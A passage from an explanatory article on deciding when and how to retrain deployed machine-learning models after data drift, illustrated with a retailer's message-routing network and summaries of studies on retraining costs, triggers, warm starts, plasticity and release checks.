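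The limit is loose partly because the proof deletes only the last retrain, and partly because it allows for both the longest possible gap before that retrain and the longest possible service after it. The same comparison works for every retrain in the schedule. Deleting one that comes g weeks after the previous training and serves for h weeks raises the error term by at most L·g·h, so in the best schedule g·h must be at least α/L, which is 25. Any two neighbouring intervals must then add up to at least ten weeks, so 26 weeks have room for at most four retrains.

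An abrupt change makes the published limit even weaker, because L reflects the largest single jump. The damaged-parcel policy makes L at least 0.076 and raises the limit to 24, although one retrain is enough. Using synthetic data, Regol and colleagues found that a schedule chosen with perfect foresight stopped retraining at an α of about 0.5, while the limit ruled out retraining only above 0.96. They had to estimate L from the largest difference they observed, so even 0.96 was not a strict guarantee. The limit is most useful for showing that a very expensive retrain is not worth its cost.

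### Estimating the gain from retraining

All these calculations need an estimate, made before retraining, of how much better a retrained model would be. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) introduced the Cost-Aware Retraining Algorithm (CARA), which starts from the deployed model's mistakes on the latest labelled data. It gives more weight to mistakes on examples that resemble the inputs the model must now classify. In the paper's example, an estate agency uses a model to predict prices, and its customers ask mostly about mansions. If the prices of studio flats change, retraining does little for those customers.

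CARA then subtracts the same weighted sum for the data on which the model was trained. Without this step, the model would look stale when customers moved to harder questions, even if retraining would produce the same model again. One version retrains when the result passes a threshold, another when the running total does, and a third at fixed intervals. All three choose their settings by testing them on past data, counting the cost of retraining.

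Mahadevan and Mathioudakis tested random forests on three real datasets. On electricity prices, CARA's threshold version averaged 2.4 retrains, compared with 20 for retraining after ADWIN alarms and 11.6 for DDM. Its total cost was 8% above the best possible, compared with 286% for ADWIN and 157% for DDM. However, they measured staleness with CARA's own formula, which favours CARA. CARA was less accurate on electricity prices, at 68% against 72% for ADWIN and 73% for DDM, and on forest-cover data, at 66% against ADWIN's 80%. On flight delays, it also retrained more often than ADWIN, averaging 27.7 retrains against 24. For the retailer, whose staff label a random sample of the same messages that the network sorts, weighting by similarity would add little.

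Regol and colleagues forecast error rates instead. Before deployment, their method trains a model on each of several past datasets and measures each model's error rate on later data. It then fits a linear regression that predicts the error rate from when a model was trained, when it is used, the gap between the two, and how much the average input has recently changed. The method turns each prediction into a probability distribution and uses these to estimate the distribution of total cost with and without retraining now. It retrains if doing so lowers the 95th percentile of that cost. It refits the regression as new error rates come in.

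The experiments compared the forecaster with CARA and three drift detectors on seven datasets, with eight decisions in each test. The figures below summarise total cost over a range of values of α, so lower is better. "Perfect foresight" is the schedule with the lowest total cost that could be chosen if all future error rates were known.

| Data | Forecaster | Best other method | Perfect foresight |
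|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 2.578 | 2.715 (CARA) | 2.422 |
| Synthetic, moving inputs | 0.383 | 0.384 (CARA) | 0.372 |
| Synthetic, moving class boundary | 0.067 | 0.073 (CARA) | 0.063 |
| Flight delays | 2.287 | 2.275 (CARA) | 2.230 |
| Fake reviews | 0.1293 | 0.1294 (CARA) | 0.1275 |
| Game critiques | 0.319 | 0.320 (CARA) | 0.317 |
| Wildlife photographs | 3.050 | 3.737 (ADWIN) | 2.497 |

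The forecaster had the lowest cost on six of the seven datasets, and CARA had the lowest on the seventh, flight delays. The forecaster's advantage was less than half a percent on three of those six. Its largest advantage, 18%, was on the wildlife photographs, the only dataset where the deployed models were neural networks. The others used XGBoost, a tree-based method. The result for neural networks comes from one dataset and three trials.

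On the electricity data, the forecaster retrained less often when retraining cost more. It retrained 0.1 times on average when the cost was high (α = 0.9) and 2.5 times when it was low (α = 0.1). ADWIN at its stricter setting retrained once on average in both cases, because a drift alarm doesn't factor in the cost. But the forecaster retrained too rarely when the cost was low. A schedule chosen with perfect foresight would have retrained 5.6 times and reached 83% accuracy, compared with the forecaster's 75%.

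The retailer might not know its α precisely. Regol and colleagues tested different assumed values on the game critiques, and total cost rose by more than 1% only when the assumed value was far from the true one. Overestimating α did more harm than underestimating it.

### Fixed schedules and triggers

Many teams skip these estimates and retrain either on a fixed schedule or after an alarm. In a study published in August 2026, Dasari compared the two approaches in 3,933 runs. Each run allowed 5, 10 or 20 retrains. The new model was ready 3 to 2,050 examples after a retrain began, depending on the run. Until then, the old model kept making predictions and no other retrain could start.

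The data were synthetic streams of 10,000 examples and streams of 50,000 records of network traffic or loans. The model was a linear classifier. Drift began halfway through each stream, and the rule either switched abruptly, changed gradually or alternated between two versions. Dasari tested three policies against never retraining:

- A *fixed schedule* spread the allowed retrains evenly over the stream.
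- An *error threshold* caused a retrain when the error rate over a recent window was too high. For the synthetic data, the window was 200 predictions and the threshold 27%.
- A *drift trigger* caused a retrain when ADWIN detected a change in the error rate.

Every policy ran in two modes. In one, the model stayed frozen between retrains, as a deployed network does. In the other, it also received a small update after every example. Dasari considered a difference practically significant if it exceeded two percentage points of accuracy and was also large relative to its variation between runs.

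When the model was updated after every example, none of the 54 comparisons between policies met this standard. Nine differences were statistically significant, but all were smaller than 1.5 points. With a frozen model, 44 of the 54 comparisons met the standard. However, half of the comparisons were with never retraining, which is easy to beat after severe drift. The table gives accuracy after the drift began, averaged over the three kinds of drift.

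| | Synthetic | Network traffic | Loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, never retrained | 50.5% | 28.7% | 48.9% |
| Frozen, error threshold | 61.1% | 75.8% | 66.7% |
| Frozen, drift trigger | 58.1% | 71.2% | 69.2% |
| Frozen, fixed schedule | 65.8% | 84.4% | 70.4% |
| Updated after every example, never retrained | 77.4% | 96.0% | 71.5% |

Updating after every example beat the best policy for a frozen model by almost 12 points on two datasets and by about one point on the loan data. The ranking of the frozen models depended on the kind of drift, as the synthetic results show.

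| Frozen model, synthetic data | Abrupt | Gradual | Recurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| Drift trigger | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrained | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The fixed schedule's advantage under abrupt and gradual drift remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Under recurring drift, the error threshold was 4.1 points ahead, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.14).

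### Why the triggers did badly

The error-threshold policy wasted its retrains on noise. Before the drift, the normal error rate on the synthetic data was 23.8%. Measured over 200 predictions, this rate has a standard error of 3.0 points, so it exceeds 27% by chance roughly one time in eight. With a frozen model and short delays, the policy used an average of 11.7 retrains before the drift and none after it. The budgets of 5, 10 and 20 also average 11.7, so no retrains were left when the drift began.

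Longer delays improved this policy. Under abrupt drift, its accuracy rose from 49.3% with the short delay to 71.7% with a delay of 520 examples. Because each retrain blocked the next, the policy used only 3.7 retrains before the drift and had some left for after it. A minimum interval between retrains would probably have had much the same effect without the delay.

ADWIN had the opposite problem under gradual drift. It used only 30% of its budget because older and newer errors differed little at any one time, and long delays then blocked many of its few alarms. On the credit card fraud data that Dasari left out of the main study, ADWIN used up its whole budget on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial configurations, because fraud was so rare that the error rate was very volatile.

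Delays can also disrupt a fixed schedule. With 20 retrains in 10,000 examples, a retrain is due every 500. If each takes 520 examples to complete, the previous one is still running when the next is due, so every second retrain is skipped and only about 10 of the 20 happen. Similarly, if the retailer scheduled a retrain every four weeks but needed five weeks to retrain and release a network, it would get a new one only every eight weeks. Delay also postpones the benefit of retraining. After the new routing policy, a two-week wait for the new network would cost $3,040 in mistakes and move the break-even point from 3.3 to 5.3 weeks after the decision.

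The study's setup favoured fixed schedules in two ways. The drift always began halfway through, so an evenly spaced schedule was certain to have about half its retrains left. And the main measure was accuracy after the drift, which doesn't count the savings from unused retrains. At the retailer's prices, ten unused retrains would save $50,000, as much as the new routing policy would cost in 33 weeks. A trigger that leaves accuracy lower can therefore still be cheaper overall.

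The finding about constant updates is harder to apply to neural networks. Small updates and full retraining move a linear classifier towards similar weights, but constant updates can cause catastrophic forgetting in a deep network. In the study, the correct label was also available immediately after every prediction, whereas the retailer's labels might take three weeks. Dasari notes that delayed labels would make the triggers worse too.

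The drift was artificial, even in the real datasets, where Dasari joined records from different periods or conditions and then imposed the three patterns. It was also severe. On the network traffic, which has two classes, the frozen model was right only 28.7% of the time after the drift, so reversing every answer would have been more accurate. The retailer's network still gets 87.4% right under the new policy. Milder drift leaves less accuracy for any retraining policy to recover, so the differences between policies should be smaller.

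### Triggers that ration their budget

A trigger can do better if it limits its own spending. Piaseczny, Shisher and colleagues (2025), in *RCCDA*, describe a policy that keeps a running debt Q. Each update adds its cost λ to the debt, and each time step subtracts the allowed average spending λ̄:

Q(t + 1) = max{0, Q(t) + λ·π(t) − λ̄},

where π(t) is 1 if the model updates at step t and 0 otherwise. The model updates when

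V × (estimated gain) > λQ + ½(λ² − 2λ̄λ).

The constant V sets how much accuracy matters relative to the budget. In the experiments, the estimated gain increased with how far the current loss was above its lowest value so far and with how much it had just risen. With λ = 1 and λ̄ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.4 when there is no debt. One update raises the debt to 0.9 and the right-hand side to 1.3, so an immediate second update requires more than three times the estimated gain. The debt returns to zero after nine steps without an update. A run of noise can therefore trigger a few updates but can't use up the whole budget.

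Piaseczny and colleagues tested update policies on image classifiers, simulating drift by replacing the images with others in a different style. Each policy could update the model in about one step out of ten. When new styles arrived in irregular spikes, RCCDA averaged 73.0% accuracy on one dataset, compared with 55.3% for a fixed schedule. On a dataset of digits where the style changed slowly, RCCDA averaged 74.6% and the fixed schedule 72.7%, a small difference given standard deviations of several points. They conclude that the timing of updates may matter less when drift is slow.

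These results differ from Dasari's partly because the studies set different limits on updating. Piaseczny and colleagues allowed about 25 updates in 250 steps, and each update was some further training on the current data. Dasari allowed at most 20 full retrains in 10,000 or more examples. When updates are small and frequent, a mistimed one does little damage. Both studies also supplied labels without delay. For a network that needs weeks of labelling and testing, a fixed schedule with a few retrains reserved for confirmed changes may be a reasonable compromise. Dasari suggests testing such hybrids but did not include any.

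### Approval as a cost

In regulated fields, a retrained network may need official approval before anyone can use it, which raises the cost and lengthens the delay. If each new version of the retailer's network needed an outside review that cost $20,000 and took 12 weeks, retraining would cost $25,000. At a saving of $1,520 a week, the new network would recover that cost after 16.4 weeks of use, which is more than 28 weeks after the decision to retrain instead of 3.3.

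In the United States, retraining a medical AI device can require a new marketing submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A manufacturer can include a *predetermined change control plan* when it first applies to market the device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without a new submission for each one. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced a December 2024 version, recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and implement them, and assess their effects.

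With a plan of this kind, the manufacturer pays much of the cost of approval upfront, and each later retrain that the plan covers becomes cheaper and faster. The manufacturer still has to validate every new version. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in a summary for a law firm's clients, note that a plan covers only specified changes and that some modifications still require a new submission. A manufacturer can easily describe in advance how it will retrain on newer scans from the same kind of machine, but it can't specify how a device should handle a disease that has not yet appeared.

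Few manufacturers have used the option. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports on research by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, who found that only 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, had authorised plans. The researchers could not identify what discouraged the other manufacturers. A manufacturer without a plan can still make some software changes without a new submission, but it has less certainty about the cost and timing of an update. The rules may also change again, because the FDA has put AI on its list of guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

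## Choosing between correction, retraining, rebuilding and a different algorithm

Larger changes to a system require more labelling and testing, so engineers should look for the smallest change that can repair the fault. The table lists six responses, from smallest to largest.

| Response | What changes | What it can repair | What it cannot repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | nothing | nothing, but it is right if the change is harmless or brief | a lasting loss of accuracy |
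| Correct the outputs | a formula applied after the network | outdated class frequencies, badly calibrated probabilities | messages with the same outputs but different correct answers |
| Continue training | the weights, starting from their current values | mistakes on inputs that were rare in training, an outdated rule | a missing input or class |
| Retrain from scratch | the weights, starting from random values | the same faults, and damage from earlier rounds of training | a missing input or class |
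| Rebuild | the inputs, label set, labelling rules or architecture | a missing input or class | a lack of correct labels |
| Replace the algorithm | the way the system learns or predicts | a rule that changes faster than engineers can retrain | answers that depend on facts nobody records |

Staff can also sort the affected messages by hand until a lasting fix is ready. *Scalability and Maintainability Challenges and Solutions in Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, lists human labelling as a tactic against data shift, along with replacing components and "unlearning" (removing the influence of particular training examples).

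### Limits of correcting the outputs

Suppose an ordinary returns message and a damaged-parcel message both have outputs of 0.95 for returns, 0.03 for delivery and 0.02 for billing. A formula that uses only these three numbers sends both messages to the same queue, which is wrong for at least one of them under the new routing policy. The label-shift correction works in January because one queue has become the best choice for all messages with the same outputs.

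Recalibration has a similar limit. It replaces each predicted probability with how often the outcome occurred among cases with similar predictions. A common version, isotonic regression, can fit only functions that never decrease, so if a model gives one borrower a higher risk of default than another, this method can't reverse their order.

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, tested this on 1.35 million loans. They trained a tree-based model on loans from before 2010 and applied it to each year's loans from 2010 to 2018. In the table, AUROC measures how well the model ranks defaulters above borrowers who repaid. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed default rates.

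| Policy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 0.035 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 0.025 |
| Retrain once and recalibrate twice, when thresholds are passed | 0.641 | 0.032 |

Recalibration reduced the calibration error by about a quarter but did not improve the ranking. It also made both measures fluctuate more from year to year than they did with no updates. Rahman and Tabassum suggest that each new calibration partly followed the noise in the previous year's data. The threshold policy kept most of the gain in ranking with a single retraining, but they chose its thresholds using the same nine years they tested it on. A lender who had to set the thresholds in advance would probably have done worse.

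### Existing weights or a fresh start

Engineers can retrain a network from its current weights, which is called a warm start, or from random weights. A warm start usually saves computing time, but the resulting network can be less accurate than one trained from random weights on the same data.

Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, randomly split sets of images in half. They trained one network on the first half until it stopped improving, then on all the images. They trained a second network from random weights on all the images. Both halves came from the same distribution, so drift cannot explain any difference between the networks. The table shows their accuracy on held-out images.

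| Model and images | Random start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| 18-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| 18-layer network, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| 18-layer network, house numbers | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| Three-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 39.4% | 36.1% |
| Logistic regression, CIFAR-10 | 33.8% | 33.3% |

The large networks fitted their training images equally well from either set of starting weights, so the problem would not have shown in the training loss. Logistic regression lost little accuracy, since its loss has a single minimum that training can reach from any starting weights. Even a few passes through the first half of the data reduced the final accuracy. Some combinations of learning rate and batch size eliminated the accuracy gap, but training then took about as long as it did from random weights.

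Ash and Adams found that images the network had already learned produced much smaller gradients than new ones, so the new images dominated training. Their remedy, "shrink and perturb", starts each round from

w_start = λ · w_old + noise, with 0 < λ < 1.

Shrinking the weights can make old messages influence training again without changing the network's decisions. In a three-layer network with no bias terms, whose hidden units pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, multiplying all the weights by λ multiplies the final scores by λ³. With λ = 0.6, scores of 6 for billing, 2 for delivery and 1 for returns become about 1.30, 0.43 and 0.22. The network still chooses billing, but its output for billing falls from 0.976 to 0.57. If billing is correct, the derivative of the loss with respect to its score grows in size from 0.02 to 0.43. When Ash and Adams added 1,000 images per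 round, shrinking with λ = 0.6 matched the accuracy of a random start and took much less time.

A warm start can still be the better choice when new data are scarce. Ash and Adams also trained networks on one dataset and then on part of another. The warm start often performed better when that part was small, but a random start often overtook it as the amount of data grew. If the retailer has only 400 new labels and no longer has its old messages, it should keep the existing weights. If it has kept the messages and relabelled those about damaged parcels, it can try both a warm start and a random one.

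More recent work has made continued training more attractive. Verwimp, Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2025), in *Same accuracy, twice as fast*, trained a network on 70 of the CIFAR-100 classes and then added the other 30. Their training included standard aids that Ash and Adams had left out, such as random cropping and a falling learning rate. An unmodified warm start reached 65.3%, only slightly below the 65.9% from a random start. They then made four changes:

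- They shrank and perturbed the old weights.
- They penalised weights for moving away from their random initial values.
- They showed the network fewer of the easiest and hardest old images.
- They lowered the learning rate four times as fast.

With all four changes, the network reached 65.9% in less than a fifth of the training steps and finished at 68.3%. Part of this gain came from the penalty, which also helps networks that start from random weights. The other changes still cut training steps by a factor of 4.3 compared with a random start that used the penalty. The method needs all the old data, and the tests covered only image classification.

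The best remedy also depends on the network. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) reports that penalties on large weights usually closed the gap in small networks but gave no advantage in the larger VGG-16, where shrinking and perturbing the weights did well, as did resetting the last layer. *Meta-learning accelerates detector design optimization* (2026) still describes the choice as a trade-off, because restarting from random weights removes the problem but discards earlier training.

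After a drift, engineers also have to decide how many new examples to collect before retraining. *When to Retrain after Drift* (2026) proposes a test that uses only the data to decide when there are enough. On motion-capture data, a small neural network retrained with this test had an average squared error of 7.1. Waiting for 128, 512 or 2,048 examples gave errors of 9.9, 23.9 and 11.0, so a larger fixed number was not always better. Incremental updating did much worse, with an error of 413. This is the opposite of Dasari's result with a linear classifier and shows that small updates can be risky in a different model.

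### Loss of plasticity

The damage from warm starts can accumulate over many rounds. A network that becomes less able to learn from new data is losing plasticity, which is a different problem from catastrophic forgetting.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained networks on a long series of tasks. In each task, the network had to tell two kinds of object apart in photographs, and later pairs were no harder than earlier ones. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did little better than a linear model, and some did worse.

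Their second experiment is closer to ordinary practice than retraining a network 2,000 times. They trained a network on five CIFAR-100 classes, then repeatedly added five more and continued training it on all the classes so far. At first this network was more accurate than one trained from scratch on the same images. It began to fall behind after 40 classes, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5% lower. Forgetting cannot explain this, because the old images stayed in the training data.

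Forty classes correspond to eight rounds of training, which would take about a year if the retailer retrained every seven weeks. Its network might last for more or fewer rounds, but a comparison made after one or two could easily miss the problem. The engineers could train a second network from random weights once a year and check whether it does better.

As the continued network lost plasticity, more of its units became almost inactive. Dohare and colleagues propose *continual backpropagation*, which resets a tiny fraction of the least-used units to new random weights at every training step. This method removed the loss of plasticity in both experiments. Shrinking and perturbing worked well on the pairs of objects but only reduced the loss of plasticity on CIFAR-100.

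Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the same effect in language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) per turn, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle they trained a copy on Vietnamese, which was not in the cycle, and measured how quickly its loss fell. Learning Vietnamese became easier at first in most of the models, but eventually became harder in all of them. The estimated turn at which the decline began was

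T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.83,

where P is the number of parameters, not counting those that represent individual tokens. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a model with a billion parameters, the formula predicts a decline after about 360 turns, or 1.8 trillion tokens. This is an extrapolation to three times the size of the largest model they tested, and the effect was small enough that differences between the training languages often obscured it.

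Three small models trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages also showed a decline, so loss of plasticity does not require changing data. None of the internal measures tested, such as weight size or the share of inactive units, consistently tracked the decline. Training a copy of the model on new data and comparing it with a fresh network is a more direct test.

### Refitting the same design or searching for a new one

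Retraining keeps the architecture and settings that engineers chose for older data. Automated machine learning, or AutoML, can search for a new *pipeline*, a combination of data preparation, learning algorithm and settings. Celik and Vanschoren (2020), in *Adaptation Strategies for Automated Machine Learning on Evolving Data*, compared six strategies:

- Never change the first pipeline.
- Update its models incrementally after each drift alarm.
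- Refit the same pipeline from scratch after each alarm.
- Search again after each alarm, starting from the best earlier pipelines.
- Search again after each alarm from the beginning.
- Search again at regular intervals.

The experiments used three AutoML systems, four real data streams and 15 synthetic ones. Each search was limited to an hour, and after an alarm the systems trained on the latest 3,000 examples. The table compares refitting with starting a new search from scratch.

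| Data | Refitting the same pipeline | Searching from the beginning |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, abrupt drift | fast recovery with GAMA, none with H2O | slower recovery with GAMA and Autosklearn, none with H2O |
| Synthetic, gradual drift | good with GAMA and Autosklearn | good with GAMA and Autosklearn |
| Synthetic, both kinds | good, except with H2O | best overall |
| Flight delays | clearly worse | better, except with H2O |
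| Electricity prices | better with Autosklearn and H2O | better with GAMA |

Whether redesigning helped thus differed among three systems that ran on the same data. Celik and Vanschoren suggest that H2O failed after abrupt drift because the linear model that combines its predictions overfitted the recent data. Starting from earlier pipelines helped GAMA, which improves pipelines by mutation and selection. It did not help Autosklearn recover from abrupt drift, probably because Autosklearn's search relied on scores from before the drift. Searches of a few minutes often did nearly as well as hour-long ones.

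Blast, an older method, did best on electricity prices and very well on flight delays without any pipeline search. It keeps several different models and uses whichever did best on the previous window of data. Replacing the algorithm can therefore take less work than repeatedly redesigning a pipeline, if labels arrive promptly. Similarly, in Katz's forecasting tests, choosing a new type of model at every review was no more accurate than doing so less often.

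A successor system searches among algorithms that update after every example. In *Online AutoML*, Celik, Singh and Vanschoren (2022) tested three ways to use the search results. The basic version always adopts the new pipeline. The second adopts it only if it beats a backup group of recent pipelines on the last 5,000 examples. The third keeps old pipelines individually and uses whichever does best. The other two generally did better than the basic version, and the one with a backup group led on flight delays and tied for first on vehicle sensor data. However, the competing methods ran on default settings, so some of the advantage came from tuning.

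Bakirov, Gabrys and Fay (2018), in *Generic adaptation strategies for automated machine learning*, had earlier found on 36 datasets that choosing among several ways to adapt was often at least as good as always using the same one. Most of the models in these studies were not neural networks, and searching over neural networks takes far longer. For the retailer, a search would rarely be the right first step. The existing architecture can learn the new routing policy, which is a simple rule, and if the messages don't mention the seller, no architecture can recover that information from them.

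### Language models and changing facts

Large language models learn from text collected up to some date, but facts keep changing after that. Concept drift occurs when the correct answer to the same question changes, for example when a shop changes how many days customers have to return a parcel. Training a new model from scratch can cost millions of dollars, so developers have good reason to look for ways to update the existing one.

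Continued pretraining means further training on newer text. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 114 monthly collections of web pages from May 2013 to July 2024. A model with 3 billion parameters trained on 110 billion tokens from the first month and then on about 2.9 billion for each later month, or 440 billion in total. For comparison, seven models were trained from scratch, roughly one every two years, which took 1.16 trillion tokens in total.

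The table shows the loss on held-out pages minus the loss of a model trained on all the months together, so lower is better. A difference of 0.08 means the model's perplexity, a measure of how uncertain it is about the next token, is about 8% higher.

| Training | Older months | Current month | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued, new pages only | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| Continued, half old pages, with a falling maximum learning rate | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
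| From scratch every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

Training only on new pages gave the best results for current and later months but caused considerable forgetting. Replaying old pages and lowering the learning rate prevented almost all of it. The continued model then matched or beat the series of fresh models, which took 2.6 times as much computing. But the fresh models were up to two years out of date when tested, which partly explains their poor results on current pages. When Li and colleagues compared models trained on equal numbers of tokens up to the same month, the fresh one did better. It also did slightly better on a set of 22 general tests.

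Replay helped on some subjects and hurt on others. Using half of each month's tokens for old pages reduced the current-month loss on documentation for NumPy, a programming library from the 1990s, from 0.070 to 0.038. It raised the loss for PyTorch, a library released in 2016, from −0.002 to 0.032, because many of the replayed pages were older than the library. Replay also helped with mathematics questions and hurt on Stack Overflow, a site for programming questions. A single replay ratio therefore can't suit facts that change at different speeds. These results measure how well a model predicts text, and a model that predicts a page well can still answer a question with an outdated fact.

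Retrieval leaves the model's weights unchanged. A search program finds current documents related to the question and adds them to the model's input. A rule that was hidden context becomes part of X, so P(Y|X) can stay the same when the rule changes. Suppose the retailer replaced its network with a language model that reads each message together with the written routing rules. The retailer would then introduce the damaged-parcel policy by editing one sentence of the rules, and a subscription queue by adding a line.

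This works only if the search finds the right document and the model follows it. If the search finds the current rule for 90% of questions and the model then applies it correctly 95% of the time, only 85.5% of answers apply the current rule correctly. The search can return an expired document, or the model can rely on what it memorised. The retailer would have to keep the documents up to date and test the whole system after each edit.

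A newer model has more recent knowledge and often better general ability, but it can't supply the retailer's private rules, which no public training text contains. Switching to it also changes many answers at once, including some that were already right, so the engineers have to test it like any other new network. If an outside company runs the model and withdraws the old version, the engineers may be unable to return to it.

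### How retraining can do harm

According to *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026), retraining too often adds computing, engineering work and operational risk. In the paper's tests with delayed labels, a cautious policy that learned when to retrain did better than a fixed schedule with a similar number of updates.

A network's past decisions can bias its new labels. Under the damaged-parcel policy, the old network sends 760 messages a week to the returns team by mistake. Suppose the team forwards only 304 of them and deals with the other 456 itself. If the engineers use each message's final queue as its correct label, most damaged-parcel messages will still be labelled "returns". The network's measured accuracy would be about 92% instead of the true 87.4%, and a network retrained on these labels would repeat the mistake. More data labelled this way would not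 help. Staff need to label a random sample according to the written rules, without seeing where the network sent each message. A lender has a harder problem, because it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

A new network can also fail on cases that the old one handled correctly. If both are 95% accurate on 10,000 messages a week, each makes 500 mistakes. If only 300 of those mistakes are on the same messages, the new network gets 200 messages wrong that the old one got right. Overall accuracy is unchanged, but customers and staff who relied on the old behaviour notice the new mistakes.

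Retraining can make a temporary change permanent. If staff send complaints about late parcels to billing during a two-week postal strike, a network trained on data from those weeks will keep sending them there after the strike. For a change that might not last, engineers could use a separate rule with an end date and leave the weights unchanged.

Finally, someone may deliberately corrupt the new data. For example, a fraudster may want certain refund requests to reach a team that checks them less carefully. The fraudster sends 200 messages containing an unusual phrase and gets them into that team's queue, where they are labeled as belonging to that team. If the retailer retrains on the week's 10,000 messages, these make up only 2%, but they may be the only examples with the phrase, so the network can learn to send any message containing it to that team. Accuracy on a test set from before the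 attack would look normal, because that set contains no such messages. Engineers can limit how many training examples come from one customer, and read groups of similar new messages before training on them.

### Checks before release

The engineers should compare the old and new networks on both old and recent messages, using labels that follow the current rules. Suppose they retrain for the damaged-parcel policy and the new network gets 95% right. On the old test set with its original labels, it would score only about 87%, because damaged-parcel messages are still labelled "returns". The old network would score 95% and appear better. Staff have to relabel those messages before the comparison. The engineers should also compare the networks on each queue separately.

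The next step is a *shadow trial*, in which the new network receives live messages but only the old network's decisions take effect. The engineers record and compare both networks' decisions. This can reveal software faults and unusual inputs that a stored test set lacks, without risk to customers.

A shadow trial also reduces the number of labels needed to compare the two networks. Where they agree, they are both right or both wrong, so only disagreements affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose they disagree on 1,000 of 10,000 messages, and that the new network is right on 760 of these, the old one on 200 and neither on 40. The new network is then 5.6 points more accurate. If staff labelled 200 randomly chosen disagreements, they could estimate this difference with a standard error of about 0.6 points. With 400 labels randomly chosen from all messages, the standard error would be about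 1.5 points. Staff would still need to label a small random sample of all messages to estimate how accurate either network is overall, because labels for disagreements alone can't show this.

The trial cannot reveal the effects of acting on the new network's decisions. For example, customers might write again if the network sends their messages to a slower team. Using the new network for 5% of messages would expose such problems while limiting the damage. The engineers should decide beforehand which results would make them stop.

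The engineers also need to be able to return to the old network, so they need to keep its weights, the software that prepares its inputs and its list of queues, and to practise the switch. Going back does not always restore the old accuracy. Under the new policy, the old network is right only 87.4% of the time, and if the company has opened a subscription queue, the old network cannot send messages to it because it was built for three queues. Staff may then have to sort subscription messages by hand until the engineers repair the new network.

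### Matching the response to the change

The table gives the usual response to each change and a circumstance that would call for a different response. The last column is based on the assumption that retrained and rebuilt networks sort 95% of each kind of message correctly, except where a needed input is missing or a message is ambiguous.

| Change | Usual response | Exception | Outcome for the retailer |
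|---|---|---|---|
| Software fault | repair the software | if the network has already trained on faulty data, also restore its earlier weights | accuracy returns without retraining |
| Covariate shift: more short messages | label some and continue training | if the network already handles the new inputs well, leave it alone | accuracy rises from 87.5% to 95% |
| Label shift: more returns in January | correct the outputs | if the wording has changed too, collect labels first | 100 more correct decisions a week |
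| The same peak every year | add the month as an input and train on several full years | with only one January on record, correct the outputs each year | no retraining needed in January or March |
| Concept drift: new damaged-parcel policy | relabel the old messages and retrain | if the policy will end within about three weeks, leave the network alone | accuracy rises from 87.4% to 95% |
| Concept drift from an unrecorded variable: more outside sellers | rebuild with the seller as an input | if the seller is unknown when a message arrives, retrain only if the smaller gain covers the cost | about 440 fewer mistakes a week, compared with 160 from retraining |
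| Novelty: subscription messages | rebuild with a fourth queue | if the billing team takes these messages, keep three queues | accuracy rises from 90.3% to 95% |
| A rule that changes every month | look up the current rule when sorting each message | if nobody records the rule but labels arrive quickly, use an algorithm that updates continually | one edit a month instead of a $5,000 retraining |
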